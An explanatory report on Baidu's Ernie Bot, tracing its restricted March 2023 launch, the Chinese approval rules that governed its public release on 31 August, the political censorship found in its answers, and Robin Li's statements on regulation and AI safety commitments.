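# Baidu's Ernie Bot and China's first approvals of public chatbots

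## What did Baidu launch in March 2023, and who could use it?

The Chinese search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan in Chinese), on 16 March 2023 and gave access to a limited group of testers and business customers. The general public got access on 31 August, after regulators had approved a first batch of such services. DW's *China* (2023) reported that Baidu was the first Chinese company to open its chatbot to everyone. It is not obvious whether the company or the state was responsible for the delay of five and a half months.

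Baidu began as a search engine in 2000. According to Baidu's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), its main app was in use on 648 million mobile devices in December 2022, and most of the company's revenue came from advertising. Co-founder Robin Li is chairman and chief executive, and holds a class of shares with ten votes each.

Ernie Bot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Baidu's family of such models, written ERNIE in capitals, dates from 2019. According to its launch release (Baidu, 2023), the company built the chatbot on ERNIE and an earlier dialogue model called PLATO. It then trained the result further with several standard techniques. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and engineers adjust it towards the ones people prefer, and retrieval, which lets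 the model look up material before it answers.

Baidu was hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised China's technology giants even though they had invested heavily in AI for a decade, according to Fortune (2023). Caixin's *China’s AI Charge Part 1* (2023) describes Li as seeing a possible threat to the whole Chinese AI sector and deciding that Baidu needed a model to match. Li led the effort himself, and the chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, was responsible for carrying it out. Alibaba, JD.com, NetEase and ByteDance were all rushing to build something similar, according to The Star's *Chip war and censorship hobble Chinese tech giants in chatbot race* (2023). Whoever came first stood to gain a lot, because OpenAI did not officially offer its products in China. Feng and Pan pointed out in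 *Chinese online search giant Baidu to launch its answer to ChatGPT* that this left a home market of a billion internet users open.

When Baidu launched Ernie Bot in March 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had not yet published rules for generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or video. It released draft rules in April.

### The presentation of 16 March

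Li spoke for about half an hour at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing, using slides and recorded video (Feng and Pan, 2023, *Baidu unveils China’s answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*). All five demonstrations were prerecorded. In them, Ernie Bot answered questions about the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, suggested a name and slogan for a company, worked through a mathematical problem, wrote a poem based on a Chinese idiom, and produced a poster, a video and speech in dialect. Baidu grouped these under literary creation, business writing, mathematics, Chinese language understanding and "multi-modal" generation (output in forms other than text). Li said that only the first three would be available at the start, according to DigiTimes.

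Li admitted that the product was unfinished. "So why are we unveiling it today? Because the market demands it," he said, as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023). In DigiTimes's slightly fuller version, he added that Baidu's partners "have been hurrying us for the launch". But according to Taylor's *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (2023), Li also said at the event that Ernie Bot was close to ChatGPT and even to GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI had released two days earlier, and that Google and Facebook had nothing on the same level.

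Li's explanation for the date is believable, but it concerns customers and competitors and doesn't mention regulators. Baidu had said in early February that its chatbot was nearly complete, and its shares had jumped almost 15 percent on the news, so a delay would have hurt the company. Baidu set the date before the bot was ready. A week before the event, employees told the Wall Street Journal that they were racing to meet the deadline while the bot still struggled with some basic functions, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Baidu Scrambles To Ready China's First ChatGPT Equivalent Ahead of Launch*.

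Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10 percent during the presentation and closed 6.4 percent down, at HK$125.10 according to Liu (2023), in *Baidu's Stock Slumps After Internet Firm Asks Users to Test ChatBot Ernie*. That took about $3 billion off the company's value. Taylor quotes one fund manager as complaining that "so far it's all just PowerPoints." The next day the shares rose about 14 percent, which more than made up the loss. The Taipei Times (2023) attributed the rally to good reviews from brokerages, including Citigroup. The Reuters reporter Baptista, in *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*, attributed it partly to strong demand from Chinese companies.

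### Who got in

Individuals needed an invitation code to use Ernie Bot. Baidu gave codes to an initial group of users and said in its release that more would follow "soon". Any company could apply to Baidu's cloud division for the API, which lets a customer's own software use the model directly, but applicants did not get immediate access. Semafor reported on launch day that people could register but that nobody knew when they would be able to start. A Baidu spokesperson had said the day before that journalists could not test the bot yet. Baidu gave no date for a public opening.

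It is unclear how many individuals had invite codes in the first days. Zhang (2023), in *Baidu's ERNIE*, wrote on 17 March that only Baidu's 650 business partners had received any, and that some Chinese media had already tried the bot. Both statements can be true, because many of the partners were media companies. By 27 March the ordinary version was open to anyone "lucky enough to get invite codes", in Baptista's words.

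The company counts that circulated that month are easy to mix up, since each measures something different:

- **650** is the number of organisations that had signed up since February as partners in Baidu's "ecosystem", with the intention of building Ernie Bot into their own products. They included state media outlets and a Shaolin temple. TechNode reported that they would get priority access. Signing up was a declaration of interest, and many had presumably not used the bot when they made it.
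- **30,000** is the number of business users that applied for API access just after the presentation. TechNode has them applying within an hour. Baidu's own release says two hours, and is the better source.
- **More than 120,000** is the number of companies that had applied to test the bot by 27 March, again on Baidu's count.

None of these figures is the number of companies using Ernie Bot. In May, Baidu was still saying that "hundreds of thousands" of businesses and other bodies were queuing to test it.

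The figure of 120,000 applicants comes from a cancelled public launch. Baidu had planned to livestream the event to the media and the public on the afternoon of Monday 27 March. That morning it cancelled the webcast and held a closed meeting for the first batch of companies testing the product, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu scraps public launch for ChatGPT-like product* (2023). Baidu cited "strong demand" from the applicants and promised more closed meetings. Its shares fell by up to 4.5 percent that morning.

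The reason is not very convincing. A webcast could have reached all 120,000 applicants at once, whereas a closed meeting reached only those already testing. Baidu may sensibly have wanted to spend its time on customers who were ready to buy, but it is unclear why it noticed this only on the day. There is no evidence that an official asked for the change, and the product seems to have been fit to show. TechNode (2023), drawing on the Chinese magazine Caijing, reported that the bot made a slide presentation and booked flights and hotels in real time at the meeting. Reporters outside the room received recorded videos. Baidu also used the meeting to introduce Wenxin Qianfan, a platform on which companies could use its models for 0.012 yuan per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

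### Why access stayed restricted

The simplest explanation is that the bot was not good enough, and several reports from March support this. Hundreds of people had been working around the clock, and ETCentric's *Baidu Rushes Ernie Launch to Meet China’s Chatbot Demand*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees complained they had too little time to build something that worked well. It also says that Baidu already planned to release the bot in stages, starting with a limited pool of users who could give feedback. In the week of the launch, Baidu asked some of its staff to try the bot under confidentiality agreements, according to the Taipei Times (2023) of 17 March. Training continued right up to the press conference, according to the Chinese outlet 36Kr, cited by TechNode. A public mistake would also have been expensive. Google's parent company had lost $100 billion in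 market value the month before, when its chatbot Bard made an error in its first advertisement.

Users who got access reacted more favourably than investors. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023) found reactions broadly positive by early April, with one detailed user review calling its mathematics better than that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Reuters tested the bot in March and found that its Chinese was good but that it made factual errors and tended to avoid political questions. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public despite factual errors, so such errors cannot by themselves explain why Ernie Bot stayed closed to the public until the end of August. Baidu admitted on 16 March that models of this type were "far from perfect", but concluded that it needed feedback from real users, which is an argument for letting more people in.

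Computing capacity is a more interesting possible explanation. A large language model needs expensive chips to produce each answer, and US export controls had cut Chinese firms off from the best ones. Other teams at Baidu had to lend their chips to the Ernie Bot project before the launch. Figures that Baidu later published suggest how limited its capacity may have been. On a May 2023 call, transcribed in Baidu's *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2023), Li said that "normalized" queries per second had risen almost tenfold since March and that the cost of running the model had fallen by nearly 90 percent. By August, according to Baidu's *BIDU Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), the increase since March had reached more than thirtyfold, with a newer model, ERNIE 3.5.

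Li did not explain what "normalized" meant. He most likely meant queries per unit of hardware, because a machine that answers ten times as many questions cuts the cost of each by 90 percent, which is the saving Li reported alongside. If so, chips that could serve 10,000 testers in March could have served 300,000 equally active ones in August, which makes a full opening in March look very expensive. But Baidu never said how many queries it could handle at first or how many chips it had set aside, so the figures cannot show that an opening was impossible. Li presented them to investors as proof of good engineering, and Baidu did not offer them as a reason for the waiting list. If capacity had been the main obstacle, a tenfold gain by May should also have brought the public release visibly closer.

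Li told investors in May that Baidu was waiting for permission. He said new technology had to pass government review before large-scale deployment, and that Baidu had applied and would release Ernie Bot widely once it got the "greenlight". BusinessWorld's *China’s Baidu confident its AI chatbot won’t make mistakes on ‘sensitive topics’* reported the same from that call. In August Baidu was still waiting. Of the three explanations for the lack of a wide release, the need for approval is the only one Baidu itself gave, and it did so two months after the launch. Neither its release of 16 March nor its reported statement of 27 March mentions approval. My reading of the evidence would be wrong if Baidu had been using the regulator as an excuse for a weak product, but that is hard to believe by the summer, when the company was telling investors that it had a better model and far cheaper answers,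 and had every commercial reason to open the bot to the public.

It is less clear whether Baidu needed official consent for the March launch itself. In February 2023 a Nikkei Asia story carried by ThePrint said that technology companies would have to report to regulators before launching services like ChatGPT. The story relied on unnamed sources, and a duty to report is weaker than a duty to get permission. There is no public evidence that Baidu sought or received official consent before 16 March. Li said in May that Baidu had applied for approval, but did not say when. Baidu may have informed officials privately, which would fit the Nikkei story. It may also have decided that an invitation-only test was not the "large-scale deployment" that Li said required approval.

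## What approval did Ernie Bot need, and how did it come?

To open Ernie Bot to everyone, Baidu had to complete a security assessment of the service and file its algorithm with the CAC. Both requirements predated the chatbot. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, traces the security assessment back to policies of 2016 and 2017.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Public Security issued the main regulation on assessments in November 2018. It applies to online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which include forums, chat rooms, short video and any other service through which people can air opinions or rouse others to act. The operator must assess the risks when such a service goes online, when new technology changes it substantially, or when its user numbers jump. A regulation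 on recommendation algorithms followed in December 2021. It requires companies to make a filing (bei'an in Chinese) in an online CAC system that describes the algorithm and their own assessment of its safety. The CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) then extended this duty to "deep synthesis", or software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Those rules took effect on 10 January 2023, two months before Baidu presented Ernie Bot.

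In March, a public chatbot already needed an assessment and a filing. But under the 2021 regulation, a company could file up to ten working days after starting its service, which sounds more like registration than permission.

### From the April draft to the July rules

The CAC's draft of 11 April, translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Translation*, reversed that order. Under Article 6, a company had to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before offering any generative AI product to the public. Some other articles were almost impossible to obey. Article 4, for example, required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no large language model of the time could guarantee.

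The final text came quickly. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the agency adopted it at a meeting on 23 May, and it issued the text with six other central bodies on 10 July. These are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force from 15 August. A comparison of the draft with the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the following changes:

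| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before release | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people; no timing stated |
| Accuracy | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
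| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Users' real names | Required | No such clause |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases not covered by other laws | None of its own; officials can still suspend the service |

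Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) described the final version as "watered-down", which is a fair description of the changes on accuracy and penalties. Deleting the real-name requirement may have changed little, because the draft had taken it from the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force.

Article 17 mattered most for Ernie Bot's release. It requires providers of services with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2021 regulation. This is narrower than the draft, but the change made no difference to Baidu, because 解 and 赵 advised their clients to read this category broadly, saying that a service that unspecified members of the public can reach may well count, even if users cannot post to each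 other. A chatbot open to everyone clearly falls within that reading.

The change of scope was more valuable to the company. Article 2 excludes organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In another Han Kun commentary, in *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) presented this exclusion as a response to public comments on the draft. The exclusion spared developers much of the compliance work while they were still building a model, and it reassured firms that wanted to use AI for their own office work. 段, 蔡 and 金 saw it as a sign of a more tolerant attitude to a technology that was still immature. If Bloomberg is right that Beijing was looking to private companies to revive a weak economy, there was also an economic motive.

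Baidu could therefore go on training its models and selling them to businesses for internal use while it waited. But according to 解 and 赵, a business customer that put the model into, say, a customer-service bot would probably be serving the public. They also warned that a test version is not automatically exempt, especially once the number of testers reaches a certain scale. They gave no figure, so it is unclear how many invitation codes Baidu could have handed out before its test became a public service.

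### Why a filing worked as a permit

Article 17 of the July rules does not mention approval, and Article 23 requires a permit only where another law does. But the press described the rules as requiring a "license" (TechNode's word), and companies acted as if they needed one.

According to 解 and 赵, a company first registers in the CAC's system, then submits the algorithm, the product and a report on the algorithm's safety. Officials have 30 working days to deal with the filing, but they often ask for more documents, so it usually takes two to three months. The security assessment covers the company's organisation and staffing, data security, user accounts and content screening. Other authorities, including the police and the industry ministry, may want their own assessments. On 22 August, a week after the Interim Measures took effect, there was still no detailed public guidance on how to assess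 a generative AI service, so a company could not tell whether it had done enough and had to wait until officials were satisfied. Because officials could keep a filing open for as long as they liked, they had much the same power as if they could refuse a licence.

Going ahead without approval also carried a visible penalty. On Tuesday 1 August Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store, according to Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. Apple told developers that it was acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government", according to the notice quoted in TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023). 解 and 赵 date what is evidently the same removal to 31 July and put the number at nearly 100. They do not name the store, but they quote more of its explanation that the apps lacked the licences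 required for deep synthesis services.

That explanation refers to the rules in force since January. Officials did not need the Interim Measures, which would not take effect for another two weeks, to have chatbots removed from app stores. Many of the apps relied on ChatGPT, a foreign model, but TechNode reported that home-grown products disappeared as well, so Baidu could not count on gentler treatment. A large listed company would have taken a serious risk by opening its bot to the public and filing the papers afterwards.

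### What was still missing after June

On 20 June the CAC published a list of 41 deep synthesis algorithms with completed filings. KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023), a translation from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, counts Ernie Bot among them. If so, it is strange that the bot stayed closed to the public for ten more weeks.

The list seems to have covered the chatbot's technology but not the chatbot as a service. *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (Global Times, 2023) lists one Baidu entry as the "PLATO large model algorithm", and PLATO is one of the two models behind Ernie Bot. Zhang (2023), in *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*, mentions a Baidu text-to-image algorithm. Neither article names Ernie Bot.

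Being on the list was not enough for other companies either. Zhang reports that it included Spark, the large language model from speech-technology company iFlytek, but Spark was not among the eight services approved at the end of August.

The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* distinguishes between filing an algorithm and filing a large model, which is the step that lets a generative AI service go online. The provincial office of the CAC receives the large-model filing and passes it to the national agency. The guide dates from after 2023, and the procedure may have been less settled in Baidu's case. But Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reported that the services approved in August had filed under the Interim Measures. Nobody could have completed such a filing in June, because the CAC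 had not yet issued the measures.

After June, Baidu still lacked clearance for the whole service, and the rules under which the CAC could give it had not yet taken effect. The approvals came 15 days after those rules took effect on 15 August. An algorithm filing alone normally took two to three months, so the CAC had probably begun reviewing the eight services well before that date. This fits Baidu's statement in May that it had already applied. It is not known whether officials also objected to something in Ernie Bot's answers over the summer.

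### The night of 30 August

According to KrASIA, Baidu announced the approval on social media at around 11 p.m. on Wednesday 30 August, and at the same time put the bot on its website and made the app available for download. A spokesman confirmed to Reuters that the company had received approval that day, as Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* reported. Baidu gave 31 August as the official opening date. Within 12 hours the app topped Apple's chart of free apps in China, and Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed 2.12 percent higher on Thursday, according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps*.

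Baidu opened Ernie Bot within an hour of getting permission, so the product was clearly ready by then.

Eight organisations were in the first batch. Pandaily lists five from Beijing: Baidu; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with its Yunque model; the start-ups Zhipu AI and Baichuan; and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with Zidong Taichu. The other three came from Shanghai: SenseTime, known for image recognition; the start-up MiniMax; and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. KrASIA reported that ByteDance had begun external testing of its chatbot, Doubao, only on 17 August. Baidu had been testing since March but got its approval on the same night as ByteDance.

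News reports that week disagreed about how many had been approved:

- **Three** is the number in TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* (2023), which names Baidu, Baichuan and Zhipu AI. DW named the same three as putting their bots online.
- **Four** is The National's count, which adds SenseTime.
- **Eight** is the number in KrASIA and Pandaily. The state newspaper China Daily named the same eight organisations, in Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*.
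- **Eleven** comes from the newspaper Beijing News, which Global Times' *Chinese ChatGPT rivals start to open access to general public* (2023) repeated. It includes Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek. Dong, reporting for TechNode, was more careful and wrote that these three were getting ready to open their bots, in addition to the first eight.

Eight is the best figure for the first batch. The smaller numbers most likely count only the companies that had announced their approval or opened their products by the time of writing. The Academy of Sciences, for instance, had approval but had not yet introduced its service, according to Bloomberg's source.

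The government does not seem to have made a formal announcement that night. Pandaily wrote that it had announced the batch, but Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and the companies themselves, and the CAC did not answer its faxed questions. On 1 September, the CAC published a second list of deep synthesis algorithms. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* connects this list with the permission to offer chatbots, but like the June list before it, it was a record of algorithms. The CAC later published a list of filed generative AI services on its website, and China Daily confirms that Ernie Bot is on it. It remains unclear when the CAC formally recorded the filing, but Baidu said it had received approval on 30 August.

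### Alibaba's absence

The most notable company missing from the first approvals was Alibaba, whose chatbot Tongyi Qianwen was one of Ernie Bot's main rivals. Neither Alibaba nor the CAC seems to have given a reason. Dong cites a report in the Chinese outlet China Star Market, in which a source at Alibaba's cloud unit said the chatbot had completed its filing and was ready for release. If that is true, Alibaba had not failed the review.

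Geography may partly explain which organisations were approved first. All eight were based in Beijing or Shanghai, while Alibaba is in Hangzhou and the three extra companies in the count of eleven are in Shenzhen and Hefei. If filings already went through provincial offices in 2023, as the Guangzhou guide describes, the offices in Beijing and Shanghai may have finished sooner. This can't be the whole explanation, because the security company 360, which is based in Beijing, was also missing from the eight.

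### Was Ernie Bot the first?

The approvals came as a batch. Free Malaysia Today called Baidu the first company to receive one, but it would be safer to say that Baidu was the first to announce one and open its service, by a matter of hours. SenseTime and others opened their own products soon after. Visit Beijing's *The first batch of large AI models open to the public* (2023) lists Baidu's and Baichuan's models together as the first language models opened to the public "through filing".

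The qualification "through filing" also matters because other Chinese chat models were already available. Zhipu AI had released ChatGLM-6B, a chat model with open weights, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it themselves. Baichuan had released an open-weight model in June and larger ones, including a version for dialogue, in July. Someone with a suitable computer and some technical skill could therefore talk to a Chinese language model weeks before Ernie Bot opened. MiniMax had also released a virtual chat app called Glow. Ernie Bot was the first approved service that anyone with a phone could use, which is still commercially valuable.

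### What the bot would not discuss

The rules suggest that the review was mainly about political content. Article 17 requires an assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how capable the model is. Article 4 begins by requiring services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibiting content that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The Interim Measures also deal with discrimination, privacy, intellectual property and excessive use by minors, but they do not require tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

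Journalists' tests found that Ernie Bot avoided some political questions. On the Monday after the March launch, Reuters asked it whether President Xi Jinping was a good leader and what he had contributed to China, and requested a poem and a portrait of him. The bot declined most of the questions and answered some with two paragraphs about Xi's education and posts, according to Asia Financial's *Let's Change the Subject*. It said it had not yet learnt how to answer, Baptista reported in *Baidu's Ernie writes poems but says it has insufficient information on Xi*. It answered more readily about foreign leaders. When asked about US President Joe Biden's relatives, it named one, Valerie Biden Owens, according to the Reuters comparison *Factbox-Ernie vs ChatGPT on global leaders*. The South China Morning Post's test that spring also found that it tended to avoid certain political questions, though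 it was better than ChatGPT at supplying recent information, according to Feng's *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot*.

These refusals began before the April draft. Baidu had run a search engine under Chinese censorship for two decades and already knew which subjects were dangerous.

The bot still avoided sensitive political questions when the CAC approved it for public use. In a test published on 2 September in Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023), it blocked a question about how many Uyghurs China had detained in the Xinjiang region. When the question used the state's own term for the detention facilities, "vocational skills education and training centres", the bot replied that they had trained tens of thousands of people and helped them to see the harm of extremism. Verdict reported that The Economist also found the bot "highly evasive" on politics after its approval. The testers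 in March and September asked different questions, so their results cannot show whether the filter became stricter over the summer.

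## What has Robin Li said about regulation and safety?

Li spoke most openly about the approval in two conference calls with investors while Baidu was still waiting for it. A company listed in the US can be sued for misleading its shareholders, but both calls opened with a notice under a 1995 US law that limits private lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", meaning plans and predictions. The law does not protect false statements about what has already happened, so Li's statement that Baidu had applied for approval is more dependable than his forecasts of how regulation would affect the company. He also had good reason to please the officials judging his product and to sound confident to shareholders.

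### The call of May 2023

Li said on the first-quarter call that Baidu had applied for approval and was awaiting the "greenlight", which is good evidence that it had applied by May. In Baidu's transcript, he says new products "must undergo government review and approval", which also shows that the company's managers saw approval as compulsory two months before the government issued the Interim Measures. His remarks do not show that the bot was otherwise ready.

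Li then presented the requirement as an advantage, saying that regulators' early involvement in generative AI would "raise the bar to entry" and that Baidu was "well positioned for that". He also praised the CAC's April draft for endorsing home-grown algorithms and deep learning frameworks (the software developers use to build and train models). Baidu owns PaddlePaddle, which Li described as the leading Chinese framework. He did not mention the draft's rule that all output be "true and accurate" in his prepared remarks.

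Kenneth Fong, an analyst at Credit Suisse, asked what extra investment Baidu would need to meet the draft rules. Li gave no figure. He said that Baidu had been in close discussions with regulators while testing the bot, and had found the principles of content review "quite similar to those applied to search". This suggests that officials were asking Baidu for much the same filtering it already did in its search engine. He added that the requirements were "not final yet".

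Li said that on "important and sensitive topics" Baidu had to make sure that the AI would not hallucinate, which means stating false things as if they were true. In the transcript he then calls this task "not trouble at all", given that a large language model is more or less probabilistic. He most likely said "not trivial at all", because a probabilistic system is harder to control. The transcript's wording makes him sound much more relaxed about the problem than he was.

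### June to August 2023

Li spoke to a different audience on 26 June, at the World Internet Conference's Nishan Dialogue in Shandong province. The conference's founders include state internet bodies as well as Alibaba and Tencent. China Daily (2023) reported that he called comprehensive legal frameworks and ethical standards vital for innovation, and said that developers should prioritise preventing risks. He also asked for flexible rules, with room for "experimentation, adaptation and course correction". As a chief executive awaiting a permit, he was unlikely to criticise the government at such an event. His request probably had little effect on the Interim Measures, which the CAC had adopted in May but not yet published.

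The measures had been in force for a week by the call of 22 August. Li said that Baidu was still waiting for approval, but that the government had become "increasingly supportive" of AI. *Baidu doubles down on LLM race* (Fan, 2023) reported the same remarks. Fong asked whether the new rules meant approval was imminent. Li replied that "we don't have an exact date for everything", though he called the trend very promising. According to Baidu's transcript, he accepted that worries about privacy, intellectual property and ethics justified some regulation, and described the final rules as more favourable to innovation than the earlier version.

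Approval came eight days later. Li may have known more than he could say, since announcing a regulator's decision in advance would have been unwise. But if his answer was honest, he could not tell shareholders when Baidu's most important new product would open to the public, which is strong evidence that Baidu did not choose the date.

Li also said on the August call that Baidu had become "a leader", possibly one of several, of a national task force on standards for large language models. The appointment was announced at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and he called it "national-level recognition and endorsement" of Baidu's models. The role was valuable because a company that helps write technical standards can steer them towards what its own products already do, but there is no sign that it led to earlier approval for Baidu. Li had an obvious motive for mentioning the role while explaining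 that Baidu had not yet been approved, because it reassured investors that the delay did not signal official disapproval.

On 31 August, when the bot opened to the public, Li said that access for hundreds of millions of internet users would bring Baidu "massive valuable real-world human feedback", according to CGTN's *Baidu leads first batch in rolling out AI chatbots to public* (2023). He said the company would use it to improve the underlying model and update the bot much faster. He had said something similar to investors in May. If the feedback was worth as much as he claimed, Baidu missed out on valuable information every month that it limited testing to invited users. But his remark is weak evidence of the feedback's value, since a chief executive on launch day will naturally say that more users make the product better.

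### Did regulation keep competitors out?

Li's remark about the bar to entry rests on the familiar argument that regulation protects established firms because they can most easily afford to comply. Baidu had long experience with search and existing working relations with the authorities. On the May call, Li said companies without such a record would "face significant challenges" in offering generative AI at scale in China. Chips, data and expertise were expensive too, and he expected "probably 2 to 3 major players" to win in the end.

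The first batch of approvals fits this poorly, because a long record was neither necessary nor sufficient for early approval. Three of the eight organisations (Zhipu AI, Baichuan and MiniMax) were start-ups with nothing like Baidu's record, and officials approved them on the same night. The batch did not include Alibaba, a far larger company with long experience of running online platforms in China.

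The requirement may even have hurt Baidu, which lost its head start over ByteDance when both got permission at the same time. Without the requirement, Baidu might have had months of public use before ByteDance's chatbot was released, if it had enough computing capacity to serve everyone.

Li's argument still holds in a weaker form. The list of approved services leaves out companies that gave up or never applied. The start-ups on it had all built their own large models, which already took a good deal of money and skill. A small firm that only wanted to build a chat app on top of ChatGPT had no realistic way to get approved. The rules did protect Baidu from that kind of competitor, but they gave start-ups like Baichuan the same protection.

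The field showed little sign of shrinking in the months that followed. Fan cites a count of at least 79 Chinese large language models as of May 2023. *Baidu reveals expectations-beating earnings and touts its new ChatGPT-like AI models* (Lim, 2023) cites an estimate of over 130 in development by November, though the two counts may use different definitions. Li still expected consolidation that November, but he attributed it to US restrictions on the sale of advanced chips.

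### Li's view by late 2025

Li spoke more frankly about Chinese regulation to an international audience, in a November 2025 interview with TIME published the following January as *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). Using self-driving cars as his example, he said that companies in the United States may go ahead unless a rule forbids it, while those in China must wait until a rule allows it. He said that Chinese companies often have to "get permission from the regulators", including for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. This matches Baidu's behavior in 2023, when it waited for approval although the written rules referred to filings.

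Campbell asked whether the United States should follow China in adopting proper regulation. Li answered that he would be "very careful about that". He said there should be guardrails, but that regulators cannot be expected to understand the technology better than its developers and should stay "a half step back" and watch how it evolves. He described rules that run ahead of the technology as a "speed bump for innovation".

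This is hard to reconcile with his May 2023 remark welcoming regulators' early involvement. The question was about American policy, which partly explains the difference, and he may also have changed his mind. But the earlier remark also suited Baidu's interests, because the company thought it was ahead and hoped the rules would hold others back. By late 2025 Baidu faced many strong competitors and had less to gain from early regulation.

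### Three meanings of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese companies and officials use it for very different problems. A promise to make AI safe may mean keeping prohibited content out of its answers, making those answers reliable, or preventing advanced AI from causing severe harm, such as by helping people build weapons or escaping human control.

Li's 2023 remarks about approval mostly concerned prohibited content. Baidu had experience with such content and a strong incentive to block it, since a chatbot that gave an unacceptable answer about politics could lose its permission to operate.

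Li treated reliability partly as a selling point. On the August call he said that ERNIE 3.5 gave "safer, more responsible and more creative responses" than its predecessor, but he didn't explain how Baidu had measured this. His May remark about hallucination concerned both reliability and content control, because he singled out sensitive topics as the area where errors mattered. A chatbot can satisfy a censor by declining to answer, but this doesn't make it more accurate on medicine or law.

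Li has said much less about severe risks. On the May call he recited four principles of AI ethics that he had drawn up in 2018. The first is that AI should be "safe and controllable", and the others concern equal access to technology, helping people to learn and grow instead of replacing them, and bringing people more freedom. These are too general for an engineer to use in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In October 2023 Baidu also established an ethics committee to "guide the practices of technology professionals", Lim reported. In the TIME interview Li said that he did not think about artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) "a lot", and doubted that one model could be best at everything. He may therefore see less reason to plan for the dangers of such systems.

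Baidu has signed one relevant set of promises. In December 2024 it was among the first 17 companies to sign the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance (2024). Signatories promise to:

- appoint a leader and a team responsible for AI safety
- test models before releasing or updating them, with the help of red-teaming experts, who try to make a model misbehave
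- protect their data and infrastructure
- tell the public about a model's capabilities and limits
- study risks at the frontier, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own

The commitments cover all three kinds of safety, but they are voluntary. Companies are expected to define "realistic safety risk baselines" themselves, and they do not have to hold back a model that fails a test.

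The alliance's partners released an updated version of the commitments in July 2025. According to the *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, the update adds a promise to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but drops the mention of agents and leaves the frontier risks undefined. Concordia AI counts five new signatories alongside the original 17. It also found that the published examples of how companies carry out the commitments were generic and revealed little about any single company. The public therefore has no good way to check whether Baidu has kept its promises.

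At least 12 companies worldwide had published or announced a frontier safety policy by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Such a policy sets out in advance which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A search found no such policy from Baidu. MLex (2025) also does not name Baidu among the Chinese companies that joined the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, under which developers promise to publish one. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments.

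Baidu may do more in private. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). But Chinese organisations can publish detailed frameworks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which was in the first batch with Baidu, published one with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's release.

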